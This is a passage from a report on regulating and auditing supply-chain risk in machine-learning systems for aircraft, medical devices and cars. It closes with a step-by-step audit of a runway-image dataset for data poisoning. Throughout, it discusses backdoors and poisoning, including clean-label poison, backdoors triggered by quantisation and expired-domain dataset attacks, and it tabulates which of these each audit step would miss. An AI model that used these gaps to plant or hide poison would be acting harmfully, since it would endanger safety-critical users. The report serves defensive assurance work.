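Objective LM-03 applies the idea of tool qualification to training. The manufacturer states what it relies on the training environment to do correctly, then qualifies the environment accordingly, which leaves room for judgement. For example, a manufacturer that can reproduce the weights on independently built software has less reason to rely on any one installation than one that trained the model once on rented machines.

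Under the paper, the manufacturer also documents any quantisation or pruning after training that could affect the model, and assesses its effect. This assessment would catch a general loss of accuracy but probably not a backdoor that quantisation activates.

If a manufacturer updates an approved model using a newer version of its training framework, it normally doesn't have to collect or label data again, but nearly all the objectives for training, testing and installing the model apply again. Staying on an old version avoids that work and reduces exposure to newly compromised packages, but leaves known security flaws unpatched for longer.

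### How EASA treats pretrained models

Under the paper, a manufacturer can take an off-the-shelf model that someone else has trained and either use it unchanged or fine-tune it, which EASA calls transfer learning.

Before reusing any model, the manufacturer carries out an impact assessment (RU-01), which compares the model's original purpose and operating conditions with the new ones and considers its performance, licence and documentation. The manufacturer then analyses whether the model's functions suit the new system (RU-02) and prepares to deactivate those it won't use (RU-03). For example, a detector trained on COCO can recognise dozens of everyday objects that a runway system doesn't need to recognise. But the manufacturer can't deactivate a backdoor this way, because it doesn't know the backdoor is there.

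A manufacturer that uses an off-the-shelf model doesn't have to repeat the training. It can rely on the supplier's documentation for several objectives about how the model was trained, including the qualification of the training environment and the reproducibility of training. If the documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must meet those objectives itself. With only the finished weights, it can't show that the supplier's training run was reproducible, so it might have to obtain the supplier's records or train its own model.

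The manufacturer also has to prepare its own test set. The reuse guidance doesn't explain how to show that the test images are independent of the supplier's training data if the supplier won't disclose that data. The simplest solution would be to use newly taken, unpublished photographs.

With fine-tuning, the full set of data and training objectives applies to the manufacturer's own work. For the base model, the guidance calls for the analyses in RU-02 and RU-03 and for careful control of its version, documentation and quality, but not for a history of its training data. EASA notes that developers generally freeze the early layers when they fine-tune, which would leave any backdoor in those layers unchanged.

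The security objectives still cover the complete system, so a regulator could raise the danger of a poisoned base model under IS-01. But the three reuse objectives would not prompt a manufacturer to look for deliberate tampering. This is probably the paper's largest gap for a runway detector that starts from public weights.

EASA also limits the possible harm by restricting which systems it accepts. Under Issue 2, it won't initially accept learning components that contain software or hardware assigned to the two highest levels of criticality, and it won't accept systems that continue to learn in service. A detector that only gives pilots extra information might qualify, but one that guided an automatic landing in fog, with no other source of position, very likely would not.

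### Aviation's next set of rules

Issue 2 is a concept paper, not law, and describes itself as preparation for formal rules. EASA published the first proposal for those rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first half of a two-stage process, with three months for comments. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards those domain-specific requirements.

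On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments accepted until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all, and extends the guidance to symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning matters for supply chains because objectives written for a fixed set of labelled images don't easily cover a simulator like the one Rathbun and colleagues tampered with.

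The agency is also working out when AI-based tools need qualification. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes the same principle that applies to older tools: a tool needs qualification if a safety-related activity relies on its output, but may not if somebody fully and independently verifies that output. For example, a manufacturer using the runway coordinates that Bougacha and colleagues' stripe detector helped correct would have to check them against an independent survey or produce evidence that the detector is reliable enough.

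Engineers also need an industry standard that turns the objectives into working practice. EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering body, are jointly developing one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE at one point aimed to publish it by the end of 2025, and its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that August. Slides from the same month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the new target. EUROCAE's annual report (2026), released that June, still listed the standard as under development.

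The standard will need supplements even after it is finished. EUROCAE lists a draft report on information security for AI-based systems, due at the end of 2026, and another on reinforcement learning and the gaps in ED-324, due in June 2027.

Commission Delegated Regulation 2022/1645, which has applied since 16 October 2025, requires approved aircraft designers and producers to manage information-security risks that could affect safety. It covers security management in general, but EASA expects organisations working with machine learning to address data poisoning during development as part of complying. European aircraft manufacturers therefore need to consider who could alter their training data even before the AI rules take effect.

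### Medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023, applies to new submissions for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide updates. It must also supply a software bill of materials covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

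The section names software components but not datasets or trained weights. A manufacturer could list the library that runs its neural network and argue that the law doesn't require it to list the public image encoder it built the network from. If someone later found a backdoor in that encoder, hospitals couldn't use the list to identify the affected devices.

The FDA's general quality rules partly fill the gap. Since February 2026 they have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for medical-device quality management. The standard requires manufacturers to evaluate their suppliers and check what they buy, in proportion to the risk. This could cover a purchased dataset, but the standard doesn't specify what checks a dataset needs.

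The FDA gives more specific advice on AI in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It asks manufacturers to describe where their data came from, how they collected and labelled it, and how they kept the test data independent of the training data. The agency also lists data poisoning, model theft and inputs altered to fool a model among the threats to consider. Even final FDA guidance of this kind is advisory, so a manufacturer can take a different approach if it satisfies the agency.

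Another FDA policy lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for certain changes to a device, such as retraining its model on scans from more hospitals. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes, how it will manage the new data, the tests it will run and the risks. As long as it follows the plan, it doesn't need a new submission for each update. Patients get improvements sooner, but poisoned scans from a new hospital could affect the device without another FDA review, so the plan's data checks and tests would have to catch them.

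### Vehicles and the evidence approach

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. It treats a dataset much like any other engineered part of the vehicle. The manufacturer specifies what the data must contain, designs and builds the dataset, verifies it, analyses how its faults could cause harm, and maintains it. This work supports an assurance argument, a structured case for why the system is safe enough. The document also has a chapter on confidence in the frameworks and tools used to develop models, which builds on ISO 26262's rules for tools.

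ISO/PAS 8800 deals mainly with errors and with models that aren't good enough for their task. Deliberate attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity and how a carmaker divides responsibility for it with suppliers. If separate teams handle the two standards, both could miss a poisoned dataset, because the safety team would look for accidental gaps and wrong labels, while the security team might concentrate on the vehicle's networks and electronics.

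Neither standard is law, but UN Regulation No. 155 is binding in the European Union and other places that apply it. Since July 2024 it has covered all new vehicles in the EU within its scope. A carmaker must have a certified cybersecurity management system and show how it handles risks from suppliers. As with the aviation security rules, the regulation covers training data only if the manufacturer or the authority treats the data as part of the supply chain.

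### Banning suppliers by country

A US Commerce Department rule in force since March 2025 bars connected passenger vehicles from using certain hardware and software with a sufficient link to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and covers communication systems and automated driving systems, which can perform the whole driving task without constant supervision. The ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. A supplier can fall under the rule because of who owns or controls it, even if its programmers work outside both countries.

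The department is concerned that those governments could force companies to hand over data or tamper with vehicles. Against that threat, a ban has an advantage over testing because it excludes a supplier whether or not anyone can find a fault in its product. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can hide a backdoor from any practical test, so good test results wouldn't rule out a backdoor that a government had compelled the supplier to plant.

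The ban does not address risks from the remaining suppliers. The malicious version in the second LiteLLM attack, in October 2026, came through an American company's official release process. Carlini and colleagues could have poisoned public datasets by buying expired domains, and a buyer in any country could do the same. A ban can also exclude an honest supplier with excellent records and admit a careless one that has none.

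The rule also generally exempts open-source software, unless a company has modified the code for its own product and hasn't shared the changes. Without this exemption, carmakers would have to establish the nationality of thousands of volunteer contributors. The rule defines the banned software as components that run in the vehicle's systems. A dataset isn't such a component, so a detector trained in Germany on images labelled by a Chinese company would not obviously fall under the ban. A trained network running in the car is harder to classify, because a file of weights is neither an ordinary program nor human-readable source code.

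A ban also requires provenance records, because country of origin isn't visible in a compiled program or a file of weights. Carmakers therefore have to investigate their suppliers, declare compliance and keep the supporting records for ten years. These records would also help in assessing evidence, since they show who made each component.

The two approaches work best together. A government can exclude suppliers whose legal position makes their assurances worthless, but manufacturers still have to examine what the remaining suppliers deliver. For a public dataset with thousands of contributors, assessing the evidence is usually the only realistic option.

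### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act contains the most direct legal language on poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against attacks on the training dataset (data poisoning) and on "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). It also names adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Measures are required only "where appropriate", so the provider chooses which to use.

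Article 10 requires much of the information needed to investigate poisoning, although it doesn't mention poisoning itself. Providers must manage how they collect data, where it comes from, and how they label and clean it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors. The article is less clear about how far back these requirements extend. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model controls its own images but may know nothing about the millions of photographs used to train the original model.

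Article 25 of the Act also requires a company that supplies components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. This duty generally doesn't apply to tools and components released under a free and open-source licence. The exemption is understandable, because volunteers could hardly sign contracts with every user, but many of the base models and training libraries described in this report come from open-source projects.

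An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard, describes measures for preventing, detecting and responding to the attacks listed in Article 15.

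Even then, aircraft and cars won't fall directly under Articles 10 and 15. Instead, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes AI rules for those industries, which is why EASA is preparing its own specifications. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the requirements more directly to medical devices, if the AI is a device or a safety component of one and the device needs an independent conformity assessment.

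### Which texts bind in December 2026

The table separates legal duties from the standards and guidance that manufacturers use to meet them. A voluntary standard can still affect what manufacturers do, because regulators often accept conformity with it as evidence of compliance and customers can require it by contract.

| Field | In force as law | Standards and guidance | Drafts and postponed duties |
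|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EU security rules for approved organisations, EU certification of navigation-data suppliers | DO-200B, DO-330, EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 3 (still proposals in September), ED-324/ARP6983 (still in development in June) |
| Medical devices | US Section 524B and FDA quality rules | IEC 62304, FDA guidance on AI | AI Act duties for regulated products, from August 2028 |
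| Vehicles | US connected-vehicle rule, UN Regulation No. 155 where countries apply it | ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/SAE 21434 | EU vehicle rules that take account of the AI Act |

None of the laws in the second column expressly requires a manufacturer to trace the data behind a pretrained model, so the manufacturer mostly has to get that information by contract. It should negotiate access to the source data, labelling instructions, training records and earlier versions before it buys, because a supplier has little reason to hand them over afterwards and may no longer have them. Free public data has no supplier to negotiate with, so the manufacturer has to reconstruct as much of its history as it can.

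## Auditing a bought-in dataset, step by step

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer buys 110,000 labelled images to train a runway detector and wants to know whether anyone has tampered with them. LARD 2.0 can serve as the example, because it is about that size and its makers have published how they built it.

### Turning operating conditions into data requirements

The auditor first needs a written standard to judge the images against. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, worked one out for the first version of LARD. They started from the positions and angles an aircraft can have during a landing and calculated where the runway would appear in the image. They used this to derive four kinds of requirement. The image source has to suit the task, the images have to cover all the operating conditions, each condition has to appear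 in the specified proportion, and the labels have to be accurate.

The requirements need numerical limits so that an auditor can tell whether a dataset meets them. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked 12,212 synthetic training images from the first version of LARD against the landing approach that LARD's makers had defined. They found that 7,868 of the images (64%) were within the limits. Nothing suggests tampering, but if a manufacturer had skipped this check, more than a third of its training images would have shown approaches the system isn't meant to fly.

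Label accuracy also needs a number, and it should be in metres on the ground. LARD 2.0's images are 1,024 pixels wide, and its published example has a 60-degree field of view, which gives a focal length f of about 887 pixels. If a runway corner is e metres too far to one side and z metres away, its label moves by about

$$\Delta \approx \frac{f\,e}{z} \text{ pixels}$$

A 3-metre error moves the corner by 9.5 pixels at 280 metres, the closest distance in the dataset, but by less than half a pixel at 6,000 metres. A two-pixel limit would therefore miss the same wrong coordinate in most of the images.

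Cappi and colleagues considered LARD's accuracy requirement met because software projects the runway corners onto each image automatically. This guarantees only that the projection is calculated correctly, so the auditor also has to check the corners' coordinates, as errors in the open OurAirports database showed.

### Rights to get in the contract

LARD's makers released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it but doesn't oblige them to tell users about changes. A paid supplier can promise more, so the manufacturer should ask for the rejected images, the reasons for rejecting them, and the names of any subcontractors, as well as the source data, labelling instructions and earlier versions recommended in the previous section. The manufacturer also needs the right to send in an auditor and to have a sample relabelled elsewhere.

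The contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing an image source, a labelling tool or a cleaning rule, and to report any break-in promptly. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that a supplier may change how it cleans its data without issuing a new version number, so that the change enters the customer's dataset unnoticed.

It helps to inspect the first batches while labelling is still under way. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, a 2025 interview study, reports that without regular reviews, labelling teams repeat mistakes from one batch to the next.

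### Tracing images to their sources

As soon as the dataset arrives, the auditor hashes every image and label, and only then picks a random sample. A supplier that knew the sample in advance could clean up just those images.

According to the project's own page, deel-ai's *LARD dataset*, the label files record each image's source, scenario, airport, runway, aircraft position and runway corners. For one image, such as an approach to runway 14R at Toulouse, the auditor would:

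1. Find the scenario file and confirm that it gives the same airport, runway and aircraft position as the label file.
2. Look up the runway's corners in the coordinate database for that image source.
3. Project the corners onto the image again with independently written software, and compare the result with the delivered label.
4. Check the corners themselves against a view from straight above the runway in the same image source.
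5. Render the scene again and compare it with the delivered image.

In the third step, the auditor can recompute every label, since Bougacha and colleagues report that labelling all the images from one source takes a few minutes. Rendering all the images from one source takes 15 to 40 hours, so it makes more sense to re-render only a sample. The new images won't match exactly if the map provider has updated its satellite pictures. The instructions for several of the image generators are also unfinished, according to the project's page.

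An official survey is of limited use for the fourth step. The same coordinates can appear in slightly different places in different map services, so Bougacha and colleagues had to build a separate corner database for each source. An auditor comparing those databases with a survey would have to tolerate differences of a few metres, and could miss an attacker's change of that size.

Ducoffe and colleagues note that Google doesn't disclose how Google Earth Studio processes its satellite images, so the auditor can trace a pixel only as far as Google, not back to the satellite.

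The auditor should also count the files, because the published image counts for LARD's first version disagree. Ducoffe and colleagues report 2,315 test images, but their listed 2,221 synthetic and 103 real images add up to 2,324. Dario and colleagues used 2,212 synthetic test images, which would bring the total to 2,315, so somebody probably swapped two digits. A repository record for the dataset, also by Ducoffe and colleagues, lists more than 1,800 real images instead of 103, so it may describe a different release. These differences look innocent, but an auditor couldn't tell from the documents alone how many images to expect.

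Licence records can be wrong too. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data comes from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that licences on popular hosting sites were missing more than 70% of the time and that error rates exceeded 50%. A wrong licence suggests that nobody checked the record against the source, though it doesn't make the dataset dangerous. LARD's first version includes real landing videos that its makers asked permission to use for academic purposes, so a manufacturer would have to ask again.

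### How many images to relabel

Recomputing labels won't reveal an error in the coordinates or a mistake in hand-drawn labels, so people also need to look at the images. If a fraction p of the images is bad and a reviewer recognises a bad one with probability d, each inspection finds one with probability pd. The chance of finding at least one in n random inspections is

$$P = 1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

For 95% confidence, n has to be about 3/(pd). The table gives the number of inspections for a dataset of 100,000 images.

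| Bad images | Reviewer spots all of them | Spots half | Spots 1 in 10 | Spots 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| 50 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 |

Where the number exceeds 100,000, even looking at every image once would not give 95% confidence. Clean-label poison looks correct to a human, so it belongs at the far right of the table or beyond it. As d approaches zero, a clean sample gives the auditor almost no information.

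Even with perfect reviewers, a clean sample only puts an upper limit on the share of bad images. If 1,200 inspections find nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 0.25% of the images are bad. A dataset of 110,000 images could still contain about 275 bad ones.

The value of d depends on what the attacker did. Suppose the attacker moved some runway corners sideways by 3 metres, and a reviewer can see a shift of three pixels or more. By the formula above, the shift would be visible only within about 890 metres of the runway. LARD 2.0 spreads its images evenly within each of three distance bands, so only about 9% were taken that close. With 250 bad images in 100,000, the auditor would need roughly 13,000 random inspections. Sampling only the close images would reduce that to about 1,200, provided they contain the same share of bad ones.

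Random sampling also works badly when the bad images are clustered. In LARD 2.0, all the images of a runway from one source share corner coordinates. The makers planned 30 images per runway and source, so changing one entry in a coordinate database would spoil about 30 of the 110,000 labels. A perfect reviewer would need to inspect about 11,000 random images to have a 95% chance of finding one of those labels. But there are only about 980 runways and five sources, so the auditor could check all of the roughly 4,900 sets of corners in an overhead view. That takes less than half as many checks and doesn't depend on which images are sampled.

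### What relabelling has found in well-known datasets

Ordinary labeling mistakes greatly outnumber any plausible number of poisoned examples. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets, then had five people check each flagged example that went to human review. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and 5.8% in the ImageNet validation set. The true rates are probably higher, since nobody checked the labels that the software hadn't flagged.

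In object detection, a label can also be missing or in the wrong place. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four popular datasets, including the street-scene datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. The table gives the errors they found as a percentage of the original labels. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was at least 80% certain based on the annotators' answers.

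| Dataset | Missing, broad count | Missing, strict count | Misplaced, strict count | Wrong class, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

Most of the gap between the two counts of missing labels comes from small or ambiguous objects. KITTI's makers also deliberately left some regions unlabelled. But the strict count for COCO is still considerable, and many runway developers start from public weights trained on COCO.

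A wrong label doesn't prove that someone has attacked the dataset. If 3.3% of the labels are wrong by accident and 0.25% of the images are poisoned, a sample of 1,200 will contain about 40 ordinary errors and three poisoned images. To tell them apart, the auditor has to look for a pattern, such as errors that all come from one annotator or that always move the runway in the same direction. Three examples may be too few to reveal a pattern, so the auditor should inspect more images from any group that looks suspicious.

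Reviewers miss things as well. After several rounds of labelling, experts judged that 3.8% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% of those in KITTI were still missing from the labels. People also tend to accept a proposed answer. For kitchen objects in COCO, annotators chose a class about 17 percentage points more often when it was proposed to them, although the effect was absent in KITTI. The auditor's reviewers should therefore mark the runway corners without seeing the supplier's labels.

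Asking annotators fewer questions to save money can make the labels worse. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators rechecked the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images that originally had 896 pedestrian labels. The researchers found 228 missing pedestrians and 156 badly placed boxes, not counting very small figures or the regions KITTI's makers had excluded. When they tested cheaper ways of relabelling, the low-quality ones introduced more errors than they removed.

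The most thorough method in that study took about 229 seconds of people's time per box. At that rate, an audit sample of 1,200 runways would take 76 hours, and relabelling one runway in each of 110,000 images would take about 7,000. For comparison, *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) puts the original labelling of nuScenes, a large driving dataset, at about 7,937 hours and $100,000. A manufacturer could easily manage the audit sample, and relabelling all the images may be feasible for a safety-critical product.

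Software can help choose which images to review. In the 2026 study, the simplest method worked best. A detector looked for objects that didn't match any existing label, and reviewers started with its most confident detections. This found 44% to 62% of the real errors, depending on the dataset, and 28% to 57% of the flagged cases were real errors. A detector trained on the suspect images might have learned the wrong labels, so the auditor should use one that wasn't.

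### Gaps, duplicates and outliers

The auditor next compares the dataset as a whole with the requirements, starting with what is missing. In LARD 2.0, quality control left about 26,000 images from Flight Simulator but only about 18,000 from Bing Maps. The auditor should count the remaining images for each runway, source and distance, because a few runways may have lost most of theirs. With the list of rejected images, the auditor could also check whether the reasons for rejecting them were genuine.

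Using the same kind of count, Cappi and colleagues found that LARD's first version had few images in which the runway looked large, which could make a detector less reliable just before landing. Image records can also be incomplete. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) assesses a vehicle detector for surveillance aircraft. Some images in the detector's dataset had no details of the lighting or weather, so nobody could fully check whether the dataset covered those conditions.

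An auditor can easily find exact duplicates by matching hashes, but finding near-duplicates requires comparing the images themselves. LARD 2.0 contains many legitimate near-duplicates because its makers rendered the same approaches in up to five image sources. If a developer split these images at random instead of by airport, versions of one scene could end up in both the training and test sets. An attacker might also copy one scene many times with a small trigger added, so the auditor should look closely at any group of near-duplicates that the scenario files don't explain.

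An auditor can start looking for outliers with simple measurements. Dario and colleagues calculated each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, then flagged images with unusual values. This worked well for images they had deliberately blurred or made foggy, but it also flagged about 19% of the ordinary test images. The detector had handled nearly four in five of those flagged ordinary images correctly. An auditor could therefore use the measurements to decide which images to look at first, but shouldn't throw out every flagged image. The measurements could also miss a traffic cone or a painted mark, which would barely change any of the four values.

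### A test set the supplier never sees

The manufacturer then trains a detector on the accepted images and tests it on photographs that the manufacturer took and kept secret. These should be real photographs, because LARD 2.0 is entirely synthetic, and Cappi and colleagues left to future work the question of how well LARD's synthetic images represent real ones.

A large number of photographs from a few airports would give false confidence. Dario and colleagues kept all the images of each runway together when they divided their data because such images are too similar to count as independent. Counting airports is safer. If the detector works at all 30 randomly selected airports in a secret test set, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than about 10% of airports. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 airports, more than the 260 in LARD 2.0.

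The test labels need an audit too. Northcutt and colleagues found that errors in the test set can make the worse of two models look better. If the share of mislabelled test examples in ImageNet rose by 6 percentage points, a smaller model would outperform a larger one on the corrected labels, but a developer who used the original labels wouldn't notice.

### Freezing the accepted version and repeating the audit

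After correcting any faults, the manufacturer stores its own copy and signs one hash that covers every image and label. The copy should include the scenario files, the corner databases, the list of rejected images and the audit results. Cesarano and Monperrus describe tools such as DVC and lakeFS that save fixed snapshots of a dataset, so the manufacturer can record the exact version used in a training run.

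The manufacturer also needs bills of materials that link that version to every model trained on it and every product that contains one of those models. An aircraft manufacturer that discovered a poisoned runway image in the dataset would have to know which aircraft to ground. Cesarano and Monperrus write that when illegal images turned up in LAION-5B, nobody could list all the image generators derived from it.

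Any change to the dataset requires a new audit, though not always a complete one. The auditor can compare the old and new hashes to find which files changed. If an update adds 500 images, somebody can inspect all of them. If the supplier corrects its runway coordinates, almost every label may change, and the auditor has to recompute them all. A new version can also change the requirements. LARD's second version narrowed the permitted sideways angle from 4 degrees to 3 but widened the range of descent angles, so an audit of the first version wouldn't cover the second.

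The conditions of use can change while the dataset stays the same. Sridhar and colleagues' vehicle detector later encountered vehicles and conditions that its training data didn't represent, and the project had no structured process for updates after certification. A manufacturer should decide in advance what will trigger a new audit, such as a new type of runway marking or a new camera.

The table applies only if the auditor carries out each step competently. None of the steps checks a downloaded base model, which could contain a backdoor even if every image is clean.

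| Audit step | Would catch | Might catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | Images recorded as outside the operating limits | Gaps that an attacker could exploit | Poison within the limits |
| Contract rights | Nothing without an inspection | Changes or break-ins that the supplier reports | Tampering that the supplier hides or hasn't noticed |
| Recomputing all labels | Labels changed after the software calculated them | Changes to recorded aircraft positions | Wrong runway coordinates, altered pixels |
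| Checking all runway corners from above | Large shifts in the coordinates | Shifts of a metre or two | Changes to individual images or labels |
| Rendering a sample again | Obvious additions to the sampled images | Small changes to pixels | Poison outside the sample, poison already in the map provider's images |
| Relabelling 1,200 random images | Visible errors, if they affect well over 0.25% of images | Rarer or less visible errors | Clean-label poison |
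| Coverage, duplicates and outliers | Missing runways, exact copies | Crude triggers, repeated scenes | Rare triggers that look natural |
| Secret test set | Widespread failures in the conditions tested | Failures at a few airports | Backdoors whose trigger isn't in the photographs |
| Freezing and hashing | Any later change to the accepted files | Nothing further | Poison that was already there |
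| New audit after each change | Files that differ from the accepted version | Poison in the new files | Anything in the old files that the first audit missed |
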